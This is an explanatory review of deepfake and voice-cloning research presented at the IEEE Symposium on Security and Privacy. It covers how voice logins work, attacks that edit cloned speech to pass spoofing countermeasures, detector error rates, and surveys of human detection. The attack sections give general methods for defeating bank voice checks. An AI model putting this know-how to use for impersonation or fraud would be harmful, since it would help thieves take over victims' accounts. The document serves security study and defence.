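# Deepfake and synthetic media studies at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

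## Deepfakes, voice authentication and how security researchers test them

A deepfake is audio, an image, a video or text that a generative model has produced to imitate a real person or event. Deepfakes matter to computer security because banks, employees and news readers treat a familiar voice or face as evidence of who is speaking and what happened. Several studies presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P) tested this evidence. In 2023, Kassis and Hengartner examined whether software can tell a cloned voice from a real one in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*. A 2024 survey examined whether people can recognise AI-generated media, and papers from 2025 studied watermarks and cryptographic proofs of a file's origin.

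S&P is an annual conference that IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has held since 1980. It began in Oakland, California, and researchers still call it "Oakland", though the 2026 meeting took place in San Francisco and the 2027 meeting will be in Montreal. Authors submit finished papers anonymously. Under the IEEE rules for 2027, reviewers question authors whose papers survive a first round, then accept or reject the papers, and each accepted paper carries a short note of the reviewers' reasons and concerns. Authors who find a weakness in a product must normally tell its vendor before the rebuttal deadline, and an ethics committee looks at papers that reviewers flag. According to a reviewer's blog post, *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, the conference accepted 253 of 1,995 submissions that year, about one in eight. An IEEE magazine and another IEEE conference have similar names. *IEEE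 Security & Privacy* is a bimonthly magazine for a wide audience, and its editors ask in the IEEE Computer Society's *Call for Papers* that authors not send research papers. The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy has its own call for papers and review process, and meets each year in a European city. Its organisers, in IEEE's *Call for Papers* for 2026, describe it as the "younger and more adventurous sibling" of S&P.

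### Synthetic media and voice cloning

Synthetic media is a wider category than deepfakes and covers any audio, image, video or text produced by a generative model, whether or not it imitates anyone. A lifelike portrait of a person who does not exist is synthetic media but not a deepfake. Researchers do not always keep this distinction. Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*, use "deepfake text" for anything a language model produces. Voice cloning means producing speech in a particular person's voice. Speech synthesis does this from text, while voice conversion alters a recording of someone else to sound like that person.

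*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023), a survey that appeared at S&P in 2024, used different generators for different media. Its faces came from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one neural network learns to make images while another learns to detect the fakes, and each improves by training against the other. Its news articles came from GPT-3, a Transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Such a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Two networks produced the speech. Tacotron 2 turned text into a spectrogram, a map of how strong each frequency is at each moment, and HiFi-GAN turned the spectrogram into sound. Image research had by then moved on to diffusion models such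 as Stable Diffusion, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. All of these systems are several generations behind the models of 2026.

Voice cloning became a practical worry in 2019. In March of that year, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed to be his boss at the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 ($243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he did. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO’s Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), he had recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice. The evidence that AI was involved is weaker than the headline suggests, and the caller may have been a good human impressionist. The evidence comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, whose fraud expert believed the thieves had used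 commercial voice software and found that one such product reproduced his own voice convincingly. According to the Daily Herald's fuller account, *An AI first* (September 2019), nobody recorded the call and the insurer did not know which software the thieves had used.

When the thieves asked for a second payment, the executive phoned his boss. He discovered the fraud when the fake "Johannes" called while he was still talking to the real one.

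### How a voice login works

The executive could judge the voice only by ear. Banks and call centres that let customers log in by voice use software to make that judgement. Kassis and Hengartner describe the strictest version, which does much more than compare voices.

Voice authentication begins with enrolment. The customer speaks some sample sentences, and the system extracts a voiceprint, which is a set of measurements that reflect the shape of the vocal tract and larynx as well as habits such as accent, rhythm and pronunciation. It stores this under the customer's name. When someone later calls or opens the app and claims to be that customer, the system picks a random phrase and asks them to repeat it within seconds.

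Three pieces of software then examine the recording. Speaker verification compares it with the stored voiceprint and accepts if the match is close enough. A spoofing countermeasure judges whether the speech came from a human or a machine, whoever the speaker is. A speech-to-text program transcribes the recording and compares the result with the phrase. Write $x$ for the recording, $v$ for the voiceprint and $t$ for the phrase, and the system lets the caller in only if

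$$\text{right speaker}(x, v) \;\wedge\; \text{human speech}(x) \;\wedge\; \text{right words}(x, t),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". One failure is enough for a refusal.

The random phrase is meant to stop replay attacks. A saved voicemail greeting matches the victim's voiceprint and is real human speech, but it contains the wrong words. A thief cannot have recorded the right ones in advance because the system has only just chosen them. A fixed pass phrase doesn't provide this protection, although some countermeasures can detect the traces that a loudspeaker leaves in the audio.

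A voice clone defeats the phrase check because a thief with a model of the victim's voice can generate whatever sentence the system asks for. The speaker check offers little protection either, since speaker verification software has long been known to accept cloned speech, though it is much better at rejecting human mimics. Against a clone, a login with all three checks is therefore about as strong as its countermeasure, the software that tries to detect machine-generated speech. Consumer assistants such as Siri do not use countermeasures, but Kassis and Hengartner name Nuance and ID R&D among the vendors that do.

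### How researchers judge attacks and detectors

A claim that an attack works needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In Kassis and Hengartner's threat model, the attacker wants to impersonate one chosen customer, which is harder than getting in as anybody. The attacker has enough recordings to train a voice model, which by 2023 standards meant about 15 minutes of speech. To log in through a banking app, the attacker must also have tricked the victim into revealing their PIN, but telephone logins don't require this assumption. A bank deciding whether a published result applies to it should check these assumptions first, because a sound result can still depend on an ability that the bank's own attackers lack.

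How much the attacker can see matters just as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows how the system works internally and can calculate which changes to a recording would fool it. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only whether the system accepts or rejects the recording. Some authors use the term more loosely and also let the attacker see the numerical score behind each decision. This helps a great deal, because the attacker can learn from a rising score that the last change was useful, but can learn very little from repeated rejections alone.

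Real systems lock after a few failed attempts. Kassis and Hengartner give the examples of a bank card that stops working after three wrong PINs and an iPhone that locks after six wrong codes. An attack that needs a thousand attempts is therefore no use against a bank, but one that usually fails may still be dangerous. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting in within $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.3$, that is 66% for three attempts and 88% for six. Assuming independence tends to overstate the attacker's chances, because a clone that is a poor likeness will tend to fail every time. Success rates measured over several attempts are therefore more informative than rates calculated from a single attempt.

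For detectors the usual measure is the equal error rate. A countermeasure gives each recording a score, and its operator sets a threshold above which a recording counts as human. A strict threshold turns away real customers, and a lax one lets in clones. Suppose a laboratory tests a countermeasure on 200 human recordings and 200 clones, with scores from 0 to 100:

| Threshold | Clones it accepts | Humans it rejects |
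|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 (15%) | 4 (2%) |
| 60 | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| 80 | 2 (1%) | 36 (18%) |

At a threshold of 60 the two errors are equally common, so the equal error rate is 5%. (The calculation is the same for speaker verification, with human impostors in place of clones.) The equal error rate is useful for comparing detectors, but it can mislead. At this threshold, a call centre that receives 10,000 calls, ten of them clones, would stop nine or ten of the clones and turn away about 500 genuine customers. The 5% was also measured on the clones in the test set, and may not hold for clones from another generator or clones that an attacker has altered to get past the countermeasure.

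Human judges need to be tested differently. Frank and colleagues showed every participant equal numbers of real and generated samples without disclosing the ratio, which puts the chance level, the score that pure guessing would earn, at 50%. The even split also keeps response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the sample is, from distorting the overall score. If nine samples in ten were real, a listener could score 90% by answering "human" every time. With an even split, a listener who cannot hear any difference and answers "human" seven times out of ten would correctly label 70% of the human recordings and 30% of the clones, for an overall score of 50%. A researcher who saw only the 30% would conclude that the clones had actively fooled her, and one who saw only the 70% would think she had a good ear.

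### What researchers knew before the 2023 attack

By 2022 the weakness of speaker verification was well known, and the defence on offer was the countermeasure, which scored well in tests and which vendors had begun to sell. Attacks that did not use voice clones looked impractical. *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues), a 2019 preprint presented at S&P in 2021, described the best-known of these, FakeBob. It adds faint noise to a person's recording until speaker recognition software identifies the speaker as someone else. Human listeners still hear the original speaker, so a fraud investigator who played the recording back would hear the wrong voice.

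FakeBob reached its chosen target 99% of the time on open-source systems. On Talentedsoft, a commercial Chinese system, it succeeded in all 100 trials, even though that system wrongly accepted ordinary impostors and wrongly rejected genuine speakers only 0.15% of the time. A very low error rate in ordinary use was therefore no evidence that a system could resist a deliberate attack. However, FakeBob needed access to Talentedsoft's scores and an average of up to 2,500 queries, so it posed little threat to a bank that locked accounts after a few failures. Microsoft Azure returned no scores, so Chen and colleagues had to prepare their recordings on a different system and rely on them working on Azure too. When Azure checked whether a caller was one particular person, it rejected 190 of 200 recordings as too noisy and accepted one. A later survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in Speaker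 Recognition Systems* (2022), also counted the several minutes that FakeBob needed per recording as a limit on its use in the real world.

Meanwhile, doubts about detectors were growing in research on text. Pu and colleagues presented their paper in May 2023, at the same meeting as the voice attack, but it had circulated since October 2022 and so reflects what was known earlier. They rebuilt six detectors of machine-written text and measured each by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are machine-written) with recall (the share of machine-written texts that are flagged). The six scored between 79.6% and 98.5% on the kind of test data the detectors' designers had used. They then bought articles from three commercial writing services and collected comments that a GPT-3 bot had posted on Reddit.

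The detector with the best laboratory score, GLTR-GPT2, fell from 98.5% to 1.6% on articles from one service and 1.0% on articles from another. It counts how many words in a text a language model would have ranked as likely, and that count changes when the text comes from a different model or from the same model with different settings. Detectors trained on news did far better on news articles, though Pu and colleagues did not test them on anything else. One of them, FAST, also tracks how people, places and things recur from sentence to sentence, where generators of the time made mistakes. It scored 94.9% and 88.5% on the two news collections, against 87.0% in the laboratory. Extra training on fresh examples also helped another detector, BERT-Defense, which rose from 28.8% to 68.9% on one service's output after training on ten real and ten machine-written articles from that service, and to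 90.4% with a hundred of each. But a defender can collect such examples only after finding out which generator is in use.

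## Whether software can tell a cloned voice from a real one

By 2023 a voice login with all three checks was only about as strong as its countermeasure, and countermeasures did well in laboratory tests. Kassis and Hengartner argued that this protection was much weaker than it looked. They reasoned that speaker verification already accepts good clones, and that countermeasures catch clones largely by incidental cues, such as the sound of pauses between words. An attacker can remove those cues without spoiling the voice or the words, so a few attempts should be enough to get into an account. Their estimate of the danger also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently and that the tested systems resemble the ones banks use. These two assumptions have the weakest evidence.

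### How the experiment worked

Kassis and Hengartner tested 14 countermeasures, five speaker verification programs and two commercial speech-to-text services, Google's and Microsoft's. The countermeasures were academic programs with equal error rates between 0.8% and 5.1% on ASVspoof, a series of public test sets for comparing countermeasures. Four of the speaker verification programs used open-source software, and the fifth was Amazon Connect Voice ID, a commercial product for call centres.

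The clones also came from ASVspoof. The researchers listened to a few thousand and kept 474 that sounded good enough to fool a person. These imitated 48 speakers and came from 13 cloning algorithms. Randomly selected clones would probably have done worse, but a real attacker would also discard poor ones. Every clone then went through the same automatic edits, which took about four seconds and were meant to remove signs of machine origin. The edits needed no feedback from the system under attack, so the attack was strictly black-box.

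### Cues that an attacker can remove

Each of the 14 countermeasures accepted between 1.9% and 4.0% of the clones before editing and between 11.6% and 65.8% afterwards. The edits were the same for all 14, so the countermeasures probably share a weakness. However, recordings tailored to one countermeasure did poorly against the others.

Part of the weakness involves the silences between words. Recordings of real people pick up small mouth and microphone sounds there, while generators of the time often left long stretches with no sound at all. Kassis and Hengartner tried removing the silences from every recording as a defence, using a countermeasure designed for speech without pauses. Its equal error rate was 24.3% even before they edited any clones. They blamed their silence-removal software for cutting too much, but the result still suggests that the countermeasure depended heavily on the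 pauses.

They also tried a countermeasure that ignores sound above 4 kHz, where speech carries less information and noise is more prominent. It accepted 0.6% of unedited clones and 11.2% of edited ones. Training on noisy recordings helped more. The most robust of the 14 countermeasures, WAV2VEC, was trained this way, and the edits raised its acceptance rate from 1.9% to 11.6%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers doubted that standard defences against adversarial audio, such as smoothing the signal, would work, but they did not test this.

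Nine of the 14 countermeasures still rejected at least three-quarters of the edited clones, so the edits must have left some of the cues that countermeasures use to detect clones. An acceptance rate of 11.6% is dangerous mainly because an attacker can try more than once.

Telephone calls made the attack harder. Phone networks discard the higher frequencies, and only eight of the countermeasures worked tolerably on the remaining audio. WAV2VEC accepted 1.5% of unedited clones by phone and 6.0% of edited ones. The other seven accepted 8% to 14% of unedited clones and 22% to 57% of edited ones. These figures are for the countermeasure alone, and a caller would still have to pass the speaker and phrase checks. Kassis and Hengartner saw a possible defence in this result. A bank could degrade the audio from its own app as a phone line does and pair it with a countermeasure trained on noise.

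### Whether the voice and the words survive

An edited clone is useless if the speaker verification software no longer accepts it as the victim's voice. The five programs accepted between 60% and nearly 100% of the unedited clones, which supports the premise that speaker verification is weak against cloning. After editing, the range was 65% to 100%. Acceptance fell from 69% to 65% on Voice ID and by about ten percentage points on Resemblyzer. It rose sharply on two programs that shared a design with a program the researchers had used to prepare the edits, so that increase is weak evidence about other products.

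There is less evidence about whether editing preserves the words. Kassis and Hengartner ran only 25 edited clones through the speech-to-text services and compared each transcript with that of the unedited version. The transcripts matched for 19 clones (76%) on Google's service and 24 (96%) on Microsoft's.

They also asked whether a human investigator would notice anything when reviewing a disputed transfer. Each of two online listening tasks had 21 participants, and one person in each failed an attention check, leaving 20 usable responses per task. In one task, listeners judged 40% of unedited clones and 55% of edited clones to be noisy. In the other, they heard pairs of recordings and answered "same speaker", "different speaker" or "not sure". They answered "different" for:

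- 18% of pairs with two real recordings of one person
- 30% of pairs with a real recording and an unedited clone of that person
- 50% of pairs with a real recording and an edited clone
- 74% of pairs with two different people

The paper describes the 50% as no better than a random guess. This overstates the attack's success, because listeners had three answers to choose from and called only 18% of the genuine pairs different. The edits made people more suspicious. The test used only six speakers, and its edited clones had all passed several countermeasures beforehand. Still, listeners who knew that some recordings were fake failed to reject half of the edited clones, so an investigator could not safely clear a transaction by ear.

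### The 99% figure

Kassis and Hengartner calculated the paper's most quoted result, a success rate of up to 99% within six attempts, without making six attempts on any account. They first found the share of the 474 edited clones that passed both a given countermeasure and a given speaker verification program. They multiplied that share by 0.86, the average success rate on the speech-to-text services, to get $P$, the chance that one attempt passes all three checks. They then used the usual formula for repeated attempts, $1-(1-P)^n$, to get the chance of success within $n$ attempts.

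Unedited clones never got past the countermeasure MCG paired with the speaker verification program ASVTarget1, so MCG looked excellent before it was attacked. Under attack, the chance $P$ of getting past both in one attempt is about 0.54. The chance of at least one success rises to $1-0.46^3$, or 90%, with three attempts and $1-0.46^6$, or 99%, with six.

Of the 70 possible pairings, only two exceeded 99%, and both used MCG. Results for other pairings were far lower:

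| Countermeasure and speaker verification | Unedited clones, six attempts | Edited clones, three attempts | Edited clones, six attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCG and ASVTarget1 | 0% | 90.07% | 99.01% |
| AASIST-L and Voice ID | 2.55% | 26.66% | 46.22% |
| WAV2VEC and Voice ID | 8.67% | 8.62% | 16.49% |
| RawDARTS and Voice ID | 5.05% | 8.10% | 15.55% |
| LCNN and Voice ID | 3.78% | 4.90% | 9.55% |

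The paper describes RawDARTS and Voice ID as the strongest combination, but in its results the attack succeeded less often against LCNN and Voice ID, at 9.55% after six attempts. The headline success rate therefore ranges from about 10% to 99%, depending on the software, and even 10% is too high for a bank that relies on voice alone.

These figures assume that attempts are independent. The researchers acknowledged that their edits involve little randomness, so replaying the same clone would gain almost nothing. They argued that an attacker can switch cloning tools or train on different recordings of the victim. This helps, but some voices may be hard to clone with any tool. Suppose half of a bank's customers are vulnerable to every clone and the other half to none. One attempt on a random customer succeeds half the time. The formula predicts a 98% chance of at least one success in six attempts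 on the same customer, but the true chance stays at 50%.

The assumption can be checked against a later study, *From One Stolen Utterance*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (S&P 2025). They measured both how often single clones succeeded and how many victims were successfully impersonated within a set number of attempts. The table compares their measurements with the formula's predictions. XTTS, VALL-E X and FreeVC are cloning tools, and Ecapa is an open-source speaker verification program.

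| System and cloning tool | Success per clone | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank app, XTTS | 45.37% | 3 | 84% | 69.45% |
| Bank app, VALL-E X | 31.48% | 3 | 68% | 66.67% |
| WeChat, XTTS | 30.00% | 10 | 97% | 57.36% |
| WeChat, VALL-E X | 24.17% | 10 | 94% | 80.56% |
| Ecapa, FreeVC | 11.23% | 10 | 70% | 36.35% |

The formula overstates success in every row, though only slightly for VALL-E X on the bank app. The app results are rough because they come from 18 volunteers, but the Ecapa result covers more than 7,000 speakers. These attackers used one tool per victim, and switching tools might narrow the gap. The 99% figure is best read as an upper estimate for the weakest software.

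### Amazon's missing countermeasure

It is unclear how far the 2023 results apply to real banks, because Kassis and Hengartner could not test a commercial countermeasure. They approached leading vendors, including Aculab and ID R&D, and got no answer. They argued from error rates that their academic substitutes were about as good. ID R&D had won the 2019 ASVspoof competition with an equal error rate of 0.22%, and the runner-up, also a proprietary system, had scored 1.86%. None of the academic programs matched the winner, but several beat the runner-up. One of these, MCG, scored 1.78% yet was the weakest against the attack, so similar error rates do not reliably indicate similar resistance.

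Amazon's Voice ID was the only commercial speaker verification product in the study, and it had no countermeasure at the time. Every combined figure for Voice ID therefore describes Amazon's speaker check used with an academic detector, a combination that nobody was selling. After the researchers reported their findings, Amazon added its own countermeasure, which they did not test.

The University of Waterloo's press statement about the paper, *How secure are voice authentication systems really?*, left out this detail. It reported a 10% success rate against Amazon Connect in one four-second attack and "over 40 per cent" in under thirty seconds. Those figures probably come from the test that paired Voice ID with AASIST-L. The success rate there was 46.22% after six attempts, which implies about 9.8% for one, and six four-second attempts take 24 seconds. This is an inference, since the statement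 does not mention a countermeasure. If it is right, readers of the statement would wrongly conclude that the clones had beaten Amazon's own defences against cloning.

### Newer clones against real logins

Wang and colleagues tested conditions closer to those at a real bank. They assumed a much less capable attacker than the 2023 paper did. This attacker had a single clip of at most 15 seconds, instead of 15 minutes of speech, and used ready-made cloning tools without editing the results. Against three open-source speaker verification programs, the best tool for each succeeded with 86% to 97% of its clones. Against a commercial service from iFLYTEK, a large Chinese speech technology company, the best tool succeeded with 81%. In a separate test, 65% of clones made from five-second clips succeeded, compared with 80% of those made from 15-second clips.

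An earlier study of fewer than 100 speakers found women's voices more than 20% easier to clone. Wang and colleagues studied about 7,000 speakers and found no significant difference between the sexes. Differences between age groups were less than six percentage points.

The most important target was the mobile app of an unnamed Chinese national bank, which asks customers to read out a new eight-digit number each time. The researchers played clones of their volunteers' voices through a phone and completed a transfer and an ATM withdrawal. With the better tool, clones of 69% of the volunteers passed the voice check within three attempts. The researchers could not see how the bank's system worked, but they tested the one customers use, including any detection it had, so the result is better evidence about deployed systems than any figure for Voice ID in the 2023 paper. The result covers only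 the voice check. The bank also uses other authentication factors, which the researchers did not try to defeat. The bank acknowledged the weakness and asked them to delay publication by six months.

No one had edited these clones to remove telltale cues, and the voice check still accepted many of them. Kassis and Hengartner's edits may no longer be necessary, since newer generators leave fewer of the old cues. Wang and colleagues ran two detectors on their clones, and the results also suggested this. AASIST, also one of the 14 countermeasures from 2023, had an equal error rate of 1.1% on ASVspoof and 46.1% on the new clones, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The rate for SSL-AS, which uses a wav2vec speech model, rose from 2.9% to 16.2%.

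### How well countermeasures work in 2026

Two studies from 2026 found much the same sharp drop in detector performance. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, worked with staff at the Chinese online bank WeBank. They trained a detector on clones from three tools and tested it on different speakers. Its equal error rate was 0.83% when the clones came from the same three tools and 24.84% when they came from eight others. Switching from Mandarin to English raised it only to between 3.5% and 4.6%, so an unfamiliar tool seems to be a much bigger problem than an unfamiliar language. However, the test with the eight new tools used only 326 recordings.

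In the same study, Hong and colleagues set a speaker verification program to accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000. It still accepted between 43% and 83% of clones, depending on the tool. They describe this as a failure of commercial systems, but they had trained the program themselves, using a public design.

Sharma and Wang (2026), in *VoxENES 2026*, tested eight existing detection systems on English and Spanish clones from ten generators, most of them released in 2025. The best system had an equal error rate of 29.0%. Four had rates of 47% or higher in the results table (five according to the text), and one of these did worse than guessing because it tended to rate clones as more human than real voices. They suspect that such detectors had learned quirks of their training data, including patterns of silence, that are absent or reversed in newer recordings. On clones from Seed-VC,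 a voice conversion system, every detector had an equal error rate of at least 41%.

Some of Sharma and Wang's results on sound quality are harder to interpret. Adding white noise to the clones improved the best detector's equal error rate from 26.7% to 17.4%, while MP3 compression worsened it to 48.4%. They processed only the clones, not the human recordings, so the detector may have been detecting the noise rather than the cloning. The 26.7% for unprocessed clones avoids this problem and is nearly as bad as the overall figure.

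A bank could hardly use a detector like this. With an equal error rate of 25%, a call centre that receives 10,000 calls from genuine customers would turn away about 2,500 of them and still let in a quarter of the clones. But all these tests used publicly available detectors or public designs, and a vendor that retrains its product for each new generator may do considerably better. Hong and colleagues found that retraining can help a lot with a known problem. Background noise had raised their detector's equal error rate to 16.2%, and training with added noise lowered it to 2.6%.

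Another approach is to make callers do something that a clone does not. People involuntarily speak louder and change their pitch in noisy surroundings, which is called the Lombard effect. Lombard-VLD, a method presented at S&P in 2025, checks for these changes. According to Wuhan University's *WHU research accepted for IEEE S&P 2025* (2025), it had error rates of 0% and 0.24% on two standard datasets and also worked with new speakers and in new environments. These rates are much lower than the detectors in the three recent studies achieved on newer clones, but they come from the developers' own university. The countermeasures of 2023 also had very low error rates until someone designed an attack against them. The obvious attack on Lombard-VLD would be a generator that imitates speech in a noisy room.

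Voice login may be receiving less attention at the conference. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Accepted Artifacts* (2026) lists only papers with public code or data. None of the titles is about voice login or detecting cloned voices, though two are about AI models that take audio as input.

### What banks and vendors have done

Amazon no longer offers Voice ID, a caller authentication service that lasted five years. It stopped taking new customers on May 20, 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025), and all access ended on May 20, 2026, according to AWS's documentation page *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*. A fraud consultant quoted by Biometric Update blamed Amazon's poor grasp of voice biometrics, and the timing doesn't show that cloning was the reason. Amazon still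 supported the use of voice security, since it directed customers to Pindrop, another company in the field.

Microsoft now owns Nuance, which Kassis and Hengartner named as a vendor with countermeasures. Nuance's Gatekeeper voice biometrics product has reached end of life, according to ValidSoft, a competitor with an interest in winning its customers. HSBC has suspended its Voice ID, Wang and colleagues report, but many other banks still use voice logins.

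Researchers mostly recommend keeping voice as one factor among several. Hengartner said in the University of Waterloo statement that he hoped companies using voice as their only factor would add others or switch to something stronger. Hong and colleagues also recommend multi-factor authentication. The extra factors limit the damage from a cloned voice as long as they do not depend on the same phone call or on a PIN the thief already has.

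The documented break-ins were demonstrations, not thefts from strangers. IT Brew's *University of Waterloo team breaks voice-authentication systems* recounts how a Vice reporter used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his own bank account in February 2023. The Chinese researchers used the voices of volunteers. In 2022 the security company Trend Micro reported that users of underground forums were discussing deepfakes as a way past banks' identity checks. Kassis told IT Brew he was sure that attacks like his would eventually happen in the real world. Some may already have happened without being recognised, because bank staff who play back a disputed call will hear what sounds like their customer.

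## Whether people can recognise AI-generated media

The small listening test of 2023 suggested that a bank's investigators could not rely on listening to detect a cloned voice. Frank and colleagues tested about 3,000 people on faces and news articles as well as voices, and concluded that most people guess. Their accuracy figures support this for the samples they used, but there is less evidence that people who guess in a survey will also be deceived in daily life.

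### How the survey worked

Frank and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their predictions and planned analysis before collecting any data. Between June and September 2022, a commercial survey company recruited 3,002 people, about a thousand each in the USA, Germany and China. The researchers then removed anyone who finished unusually quickly or slowly or gave every sample the same rating, which left 2,609.

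Each participant judged either 30 voice clips, 30 news texts or 32 faces. Half of the samples were real. Participants rated each sample from −3 ("definitely non-human") to +3 ("definitely human"). Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN produced the generated voices, StyleGAN2 the faces and GPT-3 the news texts. For each generated text, GPT-3 received the headline and summary of a real article from a national broadcaster and wrote the rest.

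The researchers picked the generated voices and texts largely at random. The faces came from an earlier study that had screened out images with obvious flaws and paired each remaining image with a similar real face. This screening probably made the faces harder to recognise as fake than typical StyleGAN2 output.

### Accuracy close to chance

Guessing would earn 50%, and most groups scored close to that:

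| Medium | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.57% | 59.15% | 51.73% |
| Images | 48.58% | 45.90% | 49.93% |
| Text | 51.50% | 54.48% | 52.45% |

Most participants were probably guessing or close to it. If everyone had flipped a coin for each of 30 samples, individual scores would have had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. In eight of the nine groups, the actual figure was between 9.4 and 11.8. The spread would likely have been wider if the average near 50% came from a mix of people who were very good at the task and people who were reliably wrong.

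The ninth group, Germans who listened to audio, had the highest average accuracy and a standard deviation of 14.0 points. Some of these listeners could evidently hear a difference. Frank and colleagues suspected that the German clips were worse, since they sounded more "robotic" and noisier than the others, but could not confirm this. The German audio group was also the only one in which age mattered much. Predicted accuracy fell from 69% among the youngest listeners to 51% among the oldest, perhaps because younger people were better at noticing the flaws.

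The researchers correctly predicted that images would be the most convincing medium. They expected text to be the least convincing, but concluded that audio was. They suggested that text was more convincing than audio because GPT-3 could continue a headline in many acceptable ways, whereas a speech generator has to voice a fixed sentence with the right pitch and rhythm. GPT-3 was also a far larger model trained on far more data. The evidence that audio was less convincing than text is thin, because it relies heavily on the German clips. American and Chinese participants scored slightly higher on text than on audio.

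### Accuracy and response bias

American listeners behaved much like the imaginary listener who hears no difference and answers "human" seven times out of ten. They rated 73.67% of the real clips as human, but also 72.20% of the generated ones. They therefore recognised only 27.80% of the generated clips, and with equal numbers of each kind their accuracy was about

$$\frac{73.67 + 27.80}{2} \approx 51\%.$$

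Other groups combined bias and accuracy differently:

| Group | Real samples rated human | Generated samples rated human | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA, audio | 73.67% | 72.20% | 50.57% |
| China, audio | 58.14% | 54.93% | 51.73% |
| Germany, audio | 76.91% | 58.93% | 59.15% |
| Germany, images | 70.86% | 78.64% | 45.90% |

Chinese listeners identified 45% of the generated clips, far more than American listeners did, but only because they were more likely to call any clip generated. They also misjudged real recordings more often, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. German participants scored below 50% on faces because they rated generated faces as human more often than real ones. They were responding to some difference between the two sets but misinterpreted it. With only 16 generated faces, a few unusually convincing ones could have produced this result.

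Bias, rather than skill at spotting fakes, also explains most of what the study found about personality. Frank and colleagues report that trust in other people, cognitive reflection and familiarity with deepfakes all significantly influenced participants' decisions. More trusting people did better on real samples and worse on generated ones in all three media. People with high scores for cognitive reflection, a measure of whether someone stops to think before answering, showed the opposite pattern.

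Trust has very little effect on overall accuracy. If the study's estimates are applied to the American audio results, a listener whose trust was one standard deviation above average would correctly identify 76.7% of real clips instead of 73.7%, but 25.7% of generated clips instead of 27.8%. Overall accuracy would rise by less than half a percentage point.

People who said they knew more about deepfakes were more suspicious of faces and texts, real or generated, but less suspicious of voices. The cause is unknown, but people who had mostly heard about fake pictures and videos may have expected a fake voice to sound more mechanical than it did.

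### From guessing to being deceived

Frank and colleagues describe generated media as "virtually indistinguishable" from real media and warn of harm. The survey result supports that warning only with several further assumptions.

The generators date from 2022 or earlier, and the researchers wrote that their conclusions would become outdated. Generators have since improved, so fakes are probably more convincing now, although people may also have learned what to listen and look for.

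Participants did not know who had sent a clip or why. In real life, that information could either expose a fake or make it more believable. For example, a request for gift cards may arouse suspicion however good the voice clone sounds, and a poor clone may succeed if the call seems to come from a relative's number.

Participants also knew that some samples were fake. The researchers speculated that people who had not been warned would do worse. Unwarned people would probably accept more fakes but also doubt fewer real recordings, so their overall accuracy might not change much. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the risk of fraud, which depends only on how often people accept fakes.

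The sample did not fully match each country's population. Only 23 of the 912 Chinese participants were 65 or older, and two-thirds had a high level of education. This probably had little effect on the averages, because age hardly mattered where people were guessing, but the study has almost no information about older people in China. The researchers did not know what devices most listeners had used, and a phone speaker can hide flaws that are audible through headphones.

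The largest gap in the survey is that participants judged only who or what had made each sample, not whether they believed it or would act on it. Readers can disbelieve a generated news article that they think a person wrote, and they can also believe one that they know came from a machine.

Frank and colleagues conclude that perfect technical detection seems unattainable and that research should focus on how to live with generative AI. They call on policymakers to regulate its use proactively, based on scientific evidence about how people perceive generated media in different settings and which uses they accept. The survey gives good reason not to rely on people to recognise generated media, but it did not test software detectors or compare regulations.

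### Newer voices

Later studies of voices have mostly found accuracy above chance, even though the generators have improved. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 American speakers with ElevenLabs' commercial service. In one test, 300 listeners recognised 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones, an average of about 64%. They had heard two examples of each kind beforehand, and they were more accurate with longer clips.

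A separate test with 304 listeners is more relevant to fraud because they judged whether two clips came from the same person without knowing that some voices were generated. They answered "same person" for about 80% of pairs that combined a real voice with its clone. The median listener gave that answer for only 11% of pairs from two different but similar-sounding people. The median listener also gave it for every pair of real clips from one speaker, so the clones were less convincing than real recordings.

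The listeners did not know the speakers, which limits what the test can show about fake calls from relatives. According to *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and close friends, so a clone that fools strangers may not fool someone close to the speaker. People are much less reliable at recognising voices they know only slightly. These may include the voice of a boss at a foreign parent company, like the one in the 2019 fraud.

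Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 players of an online listening game. The players recognised 71.2% of generated clips and 64.1% of real ones. They recognised clips from commercial services least often, at 61.3%. For the older type of system that includes Tacotron 2, the rate was 75.4%, compared with 27.80% among the Americans in the 2022 survey. The players had chosen to play a game about spotting fakes, could replay each clip, saw the right answer after every round and were much more inclined to answer "fake". These differences are a likelier explanation for the large gap than better hearing.

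People's accuracy varies widely with the test. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hearing participants recognised 90.3% of audio-only deepfakes. Deaf participants labelled 41.2% of the same deepfakes as fake, but they labelled real clips as fake about as often, so their figure reflects a bias in how they answered rather than detection. A review of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found average accuracy of 62% for audio and 55.5% across all media. The 2022 survey's finding that people were purely guessing is thus at the low end for voices, though all of these averages are too low to rely on for bank security.

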